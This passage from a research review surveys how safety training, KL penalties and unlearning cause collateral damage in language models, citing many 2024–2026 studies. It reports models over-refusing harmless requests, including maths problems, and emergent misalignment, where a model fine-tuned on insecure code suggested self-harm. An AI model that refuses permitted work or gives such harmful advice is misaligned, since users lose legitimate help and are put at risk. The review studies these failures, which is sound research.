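Very few harmful examples are enough to cause over-refusal. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, trained a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on ten examples from each of three safety datasets. The share of safe responses rose from 38% to 88–98%, but refusal of harmless XSTest requests also rose, from zero to 48–70%. With the R1-ACT dataset, the model refused 56% of harmless requests after training on ten harmful examples, but only 19% after training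 on all 959 examples, some of which were harmless. Because the full dataset differed in both size and content, this comparison can't show which reduced the over-refusal.

### The circuit-breaker retain set

In 2024, Zou and colleagues removed the examples of the model refusing harmful requests from the circuit-breaker retain set for Llama-3-8B, but kept the harmless conversations and XSTest requests. Average attack success fell from 2.5% to 0.6%, but the model also did worse on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability. Those refusals had been preserving the model's normal way of declining harmful requests. Because the harmless examples stayed in the set, the experiment doesn't show what they contributed.

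"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" measured over-refusal on 500 non-toxic requests that real users had sent to GPT-4. When circuit breakers interrupt a model's response, the model often produces gibberish instead of an apology, so the test checked for high-perplexity text (text that a language model predicts poorly) as well as refusal phrases. Circuit breakers raised the refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3 and from 2.0% to 3.4% on Mistral-7B. A version of Mistral trained against a specific attack refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a leading commercial model at the time, refused 20.6%.

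A refusal rate of 6.2% is low compared with those models' rates, but it means Llama-3 refused 31 of the 500 requests instead of 11, even though its retain set included both ordinary conversations and borderline requests. The test used a general sample of conversations, so it provides little evidence about how the model handles requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Does the kind of harmless example matter?

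A harmful request usually contains a lot of harmless content. Xue and colleagues give the example of asking how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents. Without the crime, this is a request about opening a filing cabinet and retrieving documents. The researchers call these harmless parts refusal triggers, because training pairs them with refusals along with the rest of the request.

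In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote a harmless version of each harmful training request, and a Llama-3 model modified to refuse very little was then tested on these versions. It refused 3.6% of them before training and all of them after training with $\alpha = 1$. When harmless examples carried 80% of the weight, it still refused 71.4% of them, and 45.4% of looser rewrites that dropped some of the original details. Refusal was therefore most common on requests that closely resembled the harmful examples, much as unlearning does most damage near the forget set.

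Xue and colleagues then used 248 of the harmless versions as preservation data and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and answers. The figures are percentages for the same Llama-3 model.

| Test | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0 | 57.2 | 21.1 |
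| Borderline requests refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8 | 99.9 | 59.2 |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0.0 | 95.8 | 1.0 |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8 | 99.1 | 5.4 |
| Successful attacks (SorryBench) | 85.7 | 1.4 | 8.0 |

The smaller set protected far better, so having more harmless examples isn't enough. The paper's figures show that refusal stayed above its original level on every test, although the text says it fell below. Even with the matched examples, the model refused more than half of the borderline requests.

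The matched examples also protected maths, although they were rewrites of harmful requests, so subject coverage alone can't explain the result. More likely, when Alpaca supplied the harmless examples, the model could tell them from the harmful ones by superficial differences in style or subject, without learning to recognise harm. It might then treat a maths problem as harmful. When the harmless examples closely resemble the harmful ones, intent is one of the few differences the model can use to separate them.

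Whether the model refused maths problems also depended on the training method. When Xue and colleagues trained with Alpaca using reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the model refused no maths problems. It still refused 98.5% of the borderline requests, so Alpaca did not protect those under either method.

The two harmless sets differed in size, source and answers, as well as in how closely they resembled the harmful requests. Xue and colleagues came closer to changing only the resemblance in a smaller experiment, where they replaced the harmless versions with the looser rewrites and retrained the model.

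| Harmless training examples | Everyday requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the harmful requests | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| One detail dropped | 54.6% | 3.5% |
| Free to drop several details | 60.3% | 4.2% |

Dropping a single detail made the model refuse everyday requests more than twice as often. This is the best evidence that the type of harmless data matters, but it comes from one model and one over-refusal test, and the scoring only searched for refusal phrases. Attacks also succeeded less often, so some of the difference may be because the model refuses more of everything.

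None of these studies adapted Chang and Lee's unlearning experiment to refusal training. That would require keeping the harmful examples and the number of harmless ones fixed, replacing harmless examples on one subject with examples on another, and testing the model on both subjects.

### Requests outside the harmless set

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, Shayegani, Krishna and colleagues (2026) removed harmless examples by the form of their answer. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B, which can answer questions about a picture in words or by marking a location with coordinates. Their full training set contained refusals and harmless examples in both forms. After training, the model refused 24.7% of the harmless requests in MOSSBench, a test with written answers, up from 15.3%.

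They then removed all the safety examples with written answers, both refusals and harmless ones, and refusal on MOSSBench rose to 55.0%. The model had trained on fewer refusals, so an excess of them can't explain the rise. It had still trained on harmless examples with coordinates, but these evidently did little to protect written answers. The total number of harmless examples had also fallen, so the change in their form may not explain the whole increase.

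In another run, Shayegani and colleagues removed the harmless examples meant to prevent over-refusal from the training set. The model then refused every harmless request to point out a person in a test of social bias, compared with 1.3% when those examples were included.

Before safety training, their other model, VisionReasoner-7B, refused 2.3% of harmless requests both on the social-bias test, when it answered in words, and on MOSSBench. After training, it refused 5.0% on the social-bias test and 13.0% on MOSSBench. The training set included harmless examples built like those in the social-bias test but none from MOSSBench. The larger increase on MOSSBench is consistent with this gap in coverage, but the two tests also differ in other ways, so the evidence is only correlational.

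Safety training can also reduce refusals of harmless requests, even in languages the training did not include. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) measured refusal of harmless requests written as near copies of harmful ones, before and after safety training in many languages. In five of the 16 languages left out of training (Armenian, Basque, Belarusian, Bosnian and Catalan), the average refusal rate fell from 12.7% to 1.2% for a Llama model and from 17.5% to 0.3% for Apertus, another open model.

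The benefit reached languages outside the training set. The refusal rate in Basque, which has no close relatives, fell from 22.0% to 4.9% on Llama and to zero on Apertus. The rate in Bosnian also fell, but this is weaker evidence because the training set included Croatian, which is very similar. The test counts only refusals on safety grounds, so a model that misunderstood a request and gave a useless answer would still pass. The experiment also changed the whole safety-training procedure, so it is hard to tell how much the harmless examples contributed.

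Before that training, over-refusal varied widely between languages. An OLMo model refused 10.3% of the harmless requests in English, 47.9% in Czech and 6.5% in Amharic. Gaps in its earlier safety data or differences in its proficiency across languages could have caused some of this variation. None of these studies tested dialects.

Adding harmless examples may not be enough for borderline questions in biology and security. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), by OpenAI researchers, points out that refusal training treats each request as either safe or unsafe. But the same question about how a virus enters a cell could be answered with a general explanation, which may be harmless, or a detailed laboratory procedure, which would be dangerous. The developer would have to put that question with either the harmless examples or the ones to refuse. The paper instead proposes training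 the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within safety rules.

There is little direct evidence on how harmless training data affects refusals of questions on particular subjects. OR-Bench covers ten categories of request that models commonly reject, but Xue and colleagues report only an overall refusal rate for it, so we can't tell whether medical or security questions were affected more than others.

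### Losing the ability to reason

A model that no longer refuses harmless requests can still be worse at answering them. When Shayegani and colleagues removed every example with coordinates from Qwen3-VL's refusal training data, its score on a pointing test, which measures how well it locates objects, fell from 65.5% to 6.7%. When they rewrote the refusals to include dummy coordinates, the score was 52.5%, so much of the damage depended on how the refusals were written.

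Xie and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the alignment tax in reasoning models, meaning the loss of general ability that safety training causes. Most safety datasets contain reasoning and answers written by a different model. The researchers suspected that training on this unfamiliar style pulls a model away from its own way of reasoning, even on maths problems.

The paper's method, distribution-grounded refinement, has the model rewrite each safety example in its own words before training. The model rewrites the reasoning and the final answer separately. If a rewrite runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the instructions instead of following them, the method uses the original. The table shows s1.1-7B's average accuracy on four tests of science, maths and general knowledge, and its average share of safe responses on three safety tests.

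| Safety dataset | Style of the examples | Reasoning accuracy | Safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| DirectRefusal | Rewritten | 48.7% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | Original | 40.7% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | Rewritten | 44.1% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | Original | 21.1% | 98.4% |
| R1-ACT | Rewritten | 42.3% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the examples prevented about three-quarters of the loss with DirectRefusal and over half with R1-ACT, but much less with STAR-1. It also helped a 32-billion-parameter model with DirectRefusal, whose accuracy fell from 68.4% to 47.0% with the original examples but only to 60.1% with the rewritten ones.

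This differs from a gap in coverage, which a developer would close by adding maths problems to the preservation data. Rewriting changes only the responses to existing requests. In the earlier formula for a single training step, the effect on another prompt depends on how much that prompt shares with the training prompt and on how large a change the training example requires. Rewriting makes that change smaller, while preservation data counteracts changes in the model's responses to the prompts it covers.

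If the model gives the next training token probability $p$, training raises that token's raw score in proportion to $1-p$. An unfamiliar word with a probability of 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, and a familiar one with a probability of 0.6 gets 0.4. Rewriting the training text differs from null-space projection, which restricts the direction of an update regardless of the text's style.

Xie and colleagues found that models with lower accuracy also wrote maths answers less like the original model's. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because a model that has become worse at maths will write different answers anyway. A better test kept the number of training examples at 600 and increased the share of rewritten ones from none to all, and accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. The amount of data can't explain this rise, though rewriting may also have changed the length or content of the examples.

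Other factors matter besides style. Zhang and colleagues trained their 7B model on short reasoning written by GPT-4o, without rewriting it, and the model's average reasoning score rose from 58.4% to 59.7%. Their learning rate was a tenth of what Xie and colleagues used, and they found that much higher rates reduced reasoning ability. The 100 harmless examples might also have helped, although leaving them out had little effect on reasoning.

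Even at the lower learning rate, the form of the refusals sometimes made a large difference to maths scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the harmful examples with an empty space and a stock refusal, a 32B model's score on a maths test fell from 92.2% to 52.2%. With short written reasoning, it scored 91.8%. The 7B model lost about two points with the stock refusals, so the effect varied greatly between models.

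Some of the lost accuracy may be over-refusal, since a refused maths problem counts as wrong. But in Xie and colleagues' results, the model trained on the original R1-ACT data refused fewer harmless XSTest requests than the one trained on STAR-1 (19% compared with 51%), yet its reasoning accuracy was only about half the other's. They didn't report XSTest results for the rewritten datasets, so we don't know whether training a model on its own style of refusal also makes it refuse fewer harmless requests.

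## Does a KL penalty protect behaviour on prompts outside the training set?

In reinforcement learning, the KL penalty holds a model close to its reference model only on the training prompts and the model's own answers to them. Any protection it gives on other prompts is a side effect.

InstructGPT gave an early sign in 2022 that a KL penalty can fall short of protecting behaviour on prompts outside the training set. For the reinforcement-learning stage, OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts that customers had sent to its API. The penalty kept the model close to an earlier version trained on written demonstrations, but the resulting models still scored worse than GPT-3, the original model, on some public language tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that mixing in updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these declines. People who rated answers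 to customer prompts liked the models about equally with or without the added text.

Pretraining text covers far more than customer prompts do, so we would expect this result if coverage matters. But the pretraining text also gave the model a different target. A perfect KL penalty would have kept the model identical to the version trained on demonstrations, so it would not have restored anything that version had already lost compared with GPT-3. Training on pretraining text can restore such abilities, so some of the recovery may have been a repair of earlier damage.

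### Can drift on one task predict forgetting on others?

A KL penalty on the training prompts could still protect other abilities if a model that changes little on the new task also changes little elsewhere. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) presents the best evidence that this happens.

They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on maths problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. For each task they compared supervised fine-tuning, which copies recorded answers, with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own successful attempts. They then tested the language models on six benchmarks of abilities they had before this training, including MMLU, programming and instruction following, and tested the robot on opening and closing drawers.

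When the two methods reached the same skill on the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning, without a KL penalty, had forgotten much less. Of the quantities Shenfeld and colleagues tested, the forward KL divergence between the old and new models, measured only on the new task, best predicted forgetting under both methods.

The most detailed experiment used a small network that had learned to sort handwritten digits into odd and even and to classify pictures of clothes. It was trained further on the digits, then tested for forgetting on the clothes. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even image, so the network could be right in many different ways. A curve fitted to the forward KL divergence on the digits predicted forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96. The $R^2$ was 0.93 for reverse KL, between 0.34 and 0.58 for changes in the weights, and about 0.5 for changes in internal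 activations. For the language models, the $R^2$ with forward KL was 0.71.

These are correlations, but Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the effect directly. They worked out which correct labels would move the network least from its original digit predictions, then used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. Reducing the change on digits had protected its ability to classify clothes, although the new labels concerned only digits.

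A small example shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the old model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, and a wrong answer 0.3. Rewarding both correct answers equally removes the wrong one and scales up the others to 0.71 and 0.29. The reverse KL divergence from the old model is then $\log(1/0.7)$, or 0.36. If a supervised dataset instead always records the second correct answer, training pushes that answer's probability from 0.2 to 1, and the divergence is $\log(1/0.2)$, or 1.61. Both trained models are always right, but the supervised one is much further from the old model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward finds the correct solution with the smallest reverse KL divergence from the old model.

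All of this is consistent with the idea that damage depends on overlap. In the three-weight model from earlier, lowering the target's output by 3 reduced each skill by 1, and lowering it by 1.5 would reduce each skill by 0.5. For a fixed task, the change on the target predicts the damage perfectly. But we can't use it to determine which skills are at risk, or whether a different task with the same amount of drift would do more harm.

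### Equal drift, unequal forgetting

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) tested the prediction by training Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, MMLU questions or Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. They measured the average drop in performance on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two safety tests. For two small models, they also estimated the forward KL divergence using 100 examples of the new task.

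Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit explains only 27% of the variation. The table shows some of these cases. "Own answers" means supervised fine-tuning on correct answers from the original model, and "another model's answers" means fine-tuning on answers from a much larger Llama. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several of the model's answers to the same prompt.

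| Model | New task | Training | Divergence | Points lost on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | MMLU | Own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama 1B | MMLU | Another model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama 1B | Instruction following | Another model's answers | 61.1 | 26.2 |
| Llama 1B | Countdown | GRPO | 70.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | MMLU | Own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B | Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

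The Llama model trained on Countdown with GRPO forgot nothing, although it drifted furthest of the four Llama models listed. The Qwen model trained on its own MMLU answers lost 14 points despite hardly drifting. Within a single task, GRPO always produced the smallest divergence and the least forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but of the two kinds of supervised training, the one with the larger divergence often forgot less.

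Some of the mismatch may come from how divergence was measured. Divergences were much larger on Countdown than on the other tasks under every method, perhaps because its answers were longer, so the figures may not be comparable between tasks. A developer setting one safe limit on drift for all tasks would face the same problem.

Chen and colleagues tested how much the KL penalty contributes to reinforcement learning's advantage over supervised fine-tuning in limiting forgetting. When they removed the penalty from GRPO, models learned and forgot about as much as before, except for Llama models trained on instruction following. The penalty is therefore a poor explanation for how little these models forgot. With the penalty, an eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on MMLU gained 14.6 points on that benchmark and lost nothing on other tasks on average. With supervised fine-tuning on a larger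 model's answers, it gained 11.1 points on MMLU and lost an average of 38.5 on the other tasks.

They attribute this to reinforcement learning continually training on answers the current model has just written. Fine-tuning on answers from the original model still caused forgetting, but supervised training caused little or none when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data.

### Adding the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning

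A penalty may matter more in supervised fine-tuning, which does less to keep a model near its starting point. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two three-billion-parameter models on maths and programming, with KL penalties of different strengths. Their formula averages the penalty over $x$, which also denotes the training prompts. They then tested behaviour largely unrelated to either subject, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, social bias and a preference for gaining power.

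Without a penalty, scores moved by an average of 4.68 percentage points from their original values. Coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 reduced this to 4.26, 3.80 and 2.29 points. The number of scores that clearly shifted fell from 32 of 112 to 13. This is direct evidence that a penalty on one kind of prompt can preserve behaviour on very different ones, although a weak penalty did little.

The penalty also preserved bad behaviour. Fine-tuning without the penalty improved about as many scores as it worsened, and a stronger penalty undid some of the improvements. Elcock and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning preserved the original behaviour better than supervised training with a penalty did.

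A KL penalty can reduce drift by making the model learn less of the new task. We need to measure both drift and performance on the new task to know whether the penalty protects other behaviour without limiting learning too much.

### When the behaviour to preserve is safety itself

Research on emergent misalignment examines this question. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. One model trained to write code with hidden security flaws later suggested self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models would want to prevent this without stopping customers from teaching the models new things.

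*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and separately on subtly harmful advice about law, medicine and security. It compared several ways to preserve the model's good behaviour on everything else.

The KL penalty used only the harmful training examples, so it contained no preservation data from outside the task. Another version matched the model's internal activations on the same examples. Other runs mixed in about 270 examples of harmless requests and answers from a general collection, equal to 5% of the training set. Some of these runs used randomly chosen examples, and others used those that a misaligned model would predict least accurately. A final variant used random prompts from the collection with new answers written by the original model.

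To measure broad misalignment, they asked eight open-ended questions in three formats each and had GPT-4o-mini score the answers for alignment and coherence. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment and was coherent enough to judge. They also tested whether the model had learned the bad behaviour in its training subject, such as giving bad medical advice, to see whether a defence still lets the model learn what is in the data. The table shows their results as percentages of answers, averaged over the four subjects.

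| Preservation method | Misaligned on general questions | Incoherent on general questions | Misaligned in the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty on the harmful examples | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| Activation matching on the harmful examples | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Random harmless examples | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
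| Random prompts, original model's answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Selected examples | 2.3 | 17.0 | 36.4 |
| Selected examples, refusals removed | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty prevented over 90% of the broad misalignment, even though it was never computed on general questions. It also kept the answers coherent much better than any of the harmless examples did. But the model learned only about half of the behaviour in its training data, while models trained with harmless examples learned it in full.

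Activation matching on the same harmful examples had almost no effect. Kaczér and colleagues raised its weight a hundredfold without changing the results much, so a slightly wrong weight doesn't seem to explain the failure.

Changing the strength of the KL penalty shows the trade-off more clearly. These are again averages over the four subjects.

| KL coefficient | Misaligned on general questions | Misaligned in the training subject |
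|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8% | 35.7% |
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 36.2% |
| 0.03 | 10.7% | 34.4% |
| 0.1 | 1.7% | 19.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 4.5% |

Broad misalignment fell faster than the trained behaviour, so the penalty did more than slow all learning equally. On average, though, no setting removed nearly all the broad misalignment while keeping the trained behaviour intact. Insecure code came closest, with a coefficient of 0.03 reducing broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and hardly changing the rate of bad code.

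### What the penalty can stop a model from learning

To test whether a model could still learn something harmless, Kaczér and colleagues gave the arithmetic symbols new meanings. In one version, "+" meant multiply and "×" meant add, so $4 + 2$ equalled 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model solved 30% to 38% of problems in the three versions with changed symbols. With the KL penalty, it solved 0% or 1%. The penalty did not reduce the score on problems with normal symbols, which was 48% with it and 37% without.

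The original model is very confident that $4 + 2$ is 6, and the penalty charges it for giving up that answer. Still, the size of the failure is surprising. If the penalty is forward KL with coefficient $\lambda$, and training averages both terms in the same way, the best probabilities for the next token are

$$p = \frac{t + \lambda\, p_0}{1+\lambda},$$

where $t$ puts all its probability on the recorded token and $p_0$ is the reference model's prediction. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the new answer should still get at least 91%. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than its coefficient suggests, for example if it was a sum over tokens and the ordinary loss an average. Or one pass through the data may have been too short to overcome the old habit.

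The penalty didn't always stop the model from learning tasks it was initially bad at. The original model answered none of a set of Faroese reading questions correctly. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy to 41.6% without the penalty and 44.6% with it. The answer to such a question is a passage from the text the model is given, so learning the task may not require the model to abandon answers it was sure of.

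In reinforcement learning on grade-school maths, a three-billion-parameter model improved less under stronger KL penalties. Without a penalty, its score rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With coefficients of 0.1, 0.3 and 1, it reached 87.7%, 78.3% and 61.3%, so the strongest penalty left it 5 percentage points below its score before training. Mixing in 5% harmless examples instead of using a penalty gave 91.3%. These figures are averages of three runs.

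### Selecting examples a misaligned model predicts badly

Random harmless examples have no special connection to the behaviour that fine-tuning damages. Kaczér and colleagues therefore chose examples by comparing how well aligned and misaligned models predict them. They deliberately made several misaligned models and calculated each model's average loss per token on every answer in the general collection. This loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so it rises when a model finds the text less familiar. Each example $d$ then got the score

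$$s_d = \frac{\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}(d) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d)}{\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}(d) + \varepsilon},$$

where $\overline{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{mis}}$ is the average loss of the misaligned models, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aligned}}$ is the original model's loss, and $\varepsilon$ is a constant that stops very easy answers from dominating. An answer with losses of 1.5 and 1.0 scores about 0.5, and one with losses of 2.2 and 2.0 scores about 0.1. The first is more useful for training, because becoming misaligned makes the model much worse at predicting it.

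None of the misaligned models used to select examples had trained on the subject under test. For instance, to protect a model learning insecure code, the researchers selected examples using models trained on bad legal, medical and security advice. The selection still worked, which matters because a company can't know in advance what its customers will upload.

Many of the highest-scoring examples were refusals, since misaligned models often fail to refuse harmful requests. Kaczér and colleagues noticed that training on so many refusals led to more incoherent answers to general questions, so they removed every answer with a word such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start. In the first table, this lowered incoherence from 17.0% to 13.4% and more than halved broad misalignment. A set full of refusals probably teaches the model little about answering questions it shouldn't refuse.

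Comparing random with selected examples comes close to changing only the preservation data, because both sets come from the same collection and make up the same share of the training set. With refusals removed, the selected examples left less broad misalignment than random ones in all four subjects. When the researchers increased the added data from 5% to 50%, incoherence rose to 26.4% with random examples but stayed at 13.4% with selected ones.

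The advantage of selected examples over random ones was less clear in a model with 32 billion parameters. Broad misalignment averaged 30.3% with no defence, 5.2% with random examples and 4.5% with selected examples after refusals were removed. The selected examples did better in only two of the four subjects. With the refusals left in, misalignment averaged 11.3%, much worse than with random examples. The KL penalty left the least misalignment, 2.8%, but again held back the trained behaviour, which fell from 44.4% to 18.7%. When the added data was half the size of the training set, the selected examples did better than random ones in every subject.

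### How far to trust these scores

Nearly all of Kaczér and colleagues' misalignment scores come from single training runs. They list the KL run on legal advice twice with the same coefficient, but report broad misalignment as 2.2% in one place and 3.0% in the other. If those are separate runs, the gap between them is as large as some of the differences between methods, though far smaller than the difference between the KL penalty and no defence.

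The choice of judge also affects the scores. Kaczér and colleagues repeated part of the scoring with GPT-4o and found the same ranking of methods, although the scores could shift. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when the same answers are scored with different judges or cut-offs. The usual test also doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability, so a defence could appear to prevent misalignment when it only keeps the model coherent.

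The results for mixed-in harmless examples need particular caution. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, but most of this effect came from differences in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Kaczér and colleagues were preventing misalignment during training, not curing it afterwards, but their harmless examples could have had a similar length effect if the answers differed in length from the harmful ones.

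### Moving the penalty to other prompts

Developers can compute the KL penalty on data other than the fine-tuning data. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice and computed the penalty on about 300 separate examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. They compared this with mixing the same examples into the training data, and with more complicated methods, including one that removes the part of each update that would affect those examples.

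The KL penalty gave the best balance between learning the medical behaviour and staying aligned on other questions. Simply mixing the examples into the training data did not prevent broad misalignment, because the model learned to do well on those examples and still behaved badly elsewhere. Weighting the examples heavily enough to prevent misalignment made the model learn less of the medical task.

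This seems to conflict with Kaczér and colleagues' success with a similar number of random harmless examples. The scoring could be one reason, since Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer with an alignment score below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues used a threshold of 30. The two teams also used different harmless examples, and Azarbal and colleagues' model stayed better aligned when they mixed in a more varied safety dataset instead. No experiment has compared a KL penalty on the training data with one on separate prompts using the same model and test, so it is unclear which is better.

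Azarbal and colleagues' other experiments suggest that the subject of the separate prompts matters. They fine-tuned a small Gemma model on problems about greatest common divisors. In some examples, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and the model confirmed it. The model therefore learned to agree, and afterwards it also confirmed wrong answers about other mathematics, capital cities and medicine. Examples that corrected users about capital cities didn't stop the model from confirming wrong answers about divisors; only examples about divisors did. But the results varied widely between runs.

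They found a similar pattern in an artificial task, where the model had to name a colour based on a point's position and a trigger word from one of seven categories. After they reversed two colours for words about positive emotions, the model got every other category wrong. Mixing in examples with one word from another category restored the right answers for that word and little else. With five words from that category, accuracy also improved in categories that were missing from the training data. These runs used ordinary replay, so they show how protection spreads from a sample in general but don't test how it spreads with a KL penalty.

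### After the penalty is gone

A KL penalty acts only while it is part of training. Kaczér and colleagues report that a KL penalty suppressed emergent misalignment in *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026). A very small amount of further training without the penalty was enough for the misalignment to spread beyond the training subject.

Soligo and colleagues' explanation is that a model can become misaligned in general with a smaller weight change than it needs to become misaligned in one subject alone, and that the general solution is also more stable. Similarly, in the three-weight model, protecting one skill forces training to make a larger weight change than it otherwise would, and removing the protection makes the smaller change available again. If this explanation is right, a company that fine-tunes a model under a KL penalty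 and then releases the weights can't rely on the protection to last, because anyone can continue training on the same data without the penalty.

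## Why do the usual tests miss the damage, and what kind of search finds it?

Researchers usually check an unlearned model for collateral damage with general benchmarks, and the results often look reassuring. When Ko and colleagues tested the RMU model that Li and colleagues released, it answered 57.4% of MMLU questions correctly, compared with 58.5% for the original model. But on harmless questions about topics close to the forget set, the average quality of its answers fell from 7.8 to 4.5 out of 10. When they asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, the model produced unintelligible fragments.

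A benchmark can miss this damage because its questions resemble the preservation data, because its average score hides the lost answers, or because a model can pass it without writing a sentence.

### Testing on the preservation data

Ko and colleagues also tested three methods on a forget set of 50 harmful examples about subjects such as drugs and weapons, using TruthfulQA as the retain set for all three. Researchers also use TruthfulQA as a benchmark for unlearned models, so here the models were tested on questions they had trained on. The table gives scores before and after unlearning.

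| Method | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Related harmless questions (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues' gradient ascent | 56.0% → 60.7% | 53.5% → 51.2% | 6.7 → 5.1 | 7.3 → 3.5 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 56.0% → 58.1% | 53.5% → 51.6% | 6.7 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 2.3 |
| NPO with ordinary loss | 56.0% → 57.5% | 53.5% → 53.6% | 6.7 → 6.0 | 7.3 → 3.7 |
| RMU (retain set: WikiText) | 55.3% → 55.3% | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.3 → 7.0 | 7.8 → 4.5 |

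TruthfulQA scores rose under all three methods, while the quality of answers to related harmless questions fell by about half or more. The other benchmarks detected some of the damage. Yao and colleagues' method lowered the MT-Bench score by 1.6 points and accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, from 79.9% to 69.2%. RMU hardly changed ARC-Easy accuracy.

In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how misleading it is to test a model on its own retain set. They made a small Llama model forget the Challenger space shuttle disaster, using data from an older benchmark that tests retention with the same questions used in training. They also asked new questions about closely related topics. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

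| Method | Retained questions used in training | New questions on related topics |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7 | 36.0 |
| Gradient ascent with ordinary loss | 44.9 | 13.6 |
| NPO | 76.5 | 20.8 |
| RMU | 26.1 | 37.6 |

With NPO, the model learned many of the retained answers during unlearning but lost related facts that were not in the retain set. On the older test, the model would appear to have improved. RMU shows no such gap between retained answers and related facts, probably because it doesn't train the model to give the recorded answers.

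A test can also be too easy because its questions are far from the forget set. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, replaced the wrong options in retained multiple-choice questions with words associated with the forget set. This change could make an unlearned model's score collapse, and it hurt the model more after unlearning than before. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that widely separated forget and retain sets make unlearning look better than it is.

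### Averages that hide lost answers

A benchmark average barely changes when the damage is confined to a small subject, as with the couch images in Dolgova and Stich's experiment. Even that small drop can disappear if the model improves on other subjects.

A model that scores 70% on 1,000 questions both before and after training may have lost 100 correct answers and gained 100 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, therefore compare individual answers. They count the questions a model got right before training and wrong afterwards, and separately those that went from wrong to right.

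Some of those changes are just luck, since a model that guesses may be right once and wrong the next time. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share lost by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}),$$

where $a$ is accuracy. With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 3%, so they would put 30 of the 100 lost answers down to luck. The correction may be too small. Under their assumptions, the model guesses on 400 of the questions. If it guesses on the same 400 both times, we would expect about 75 to go from right to wrong by chance.

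Harmon and colleagues applied this method to almost 30 combinations of models and ordinary training methods, such as instruction tuning. They found mostly low to moderate forgetting, with more on questions about culture and general knowledge. So looking at individual answers doesn't always uncover serious damage, though none of these training runs was meant to remove knowledge. Some of the lost answers may be recoverable. For instance, one model trained further on code could answer a question about the US president but then carried on writing code, which made the answer hard to extract.

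Losses can also build up while the average score stays flat. *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (2026) tracked a model during reinforcement learning. Accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising.

### Passing a test without writing anything

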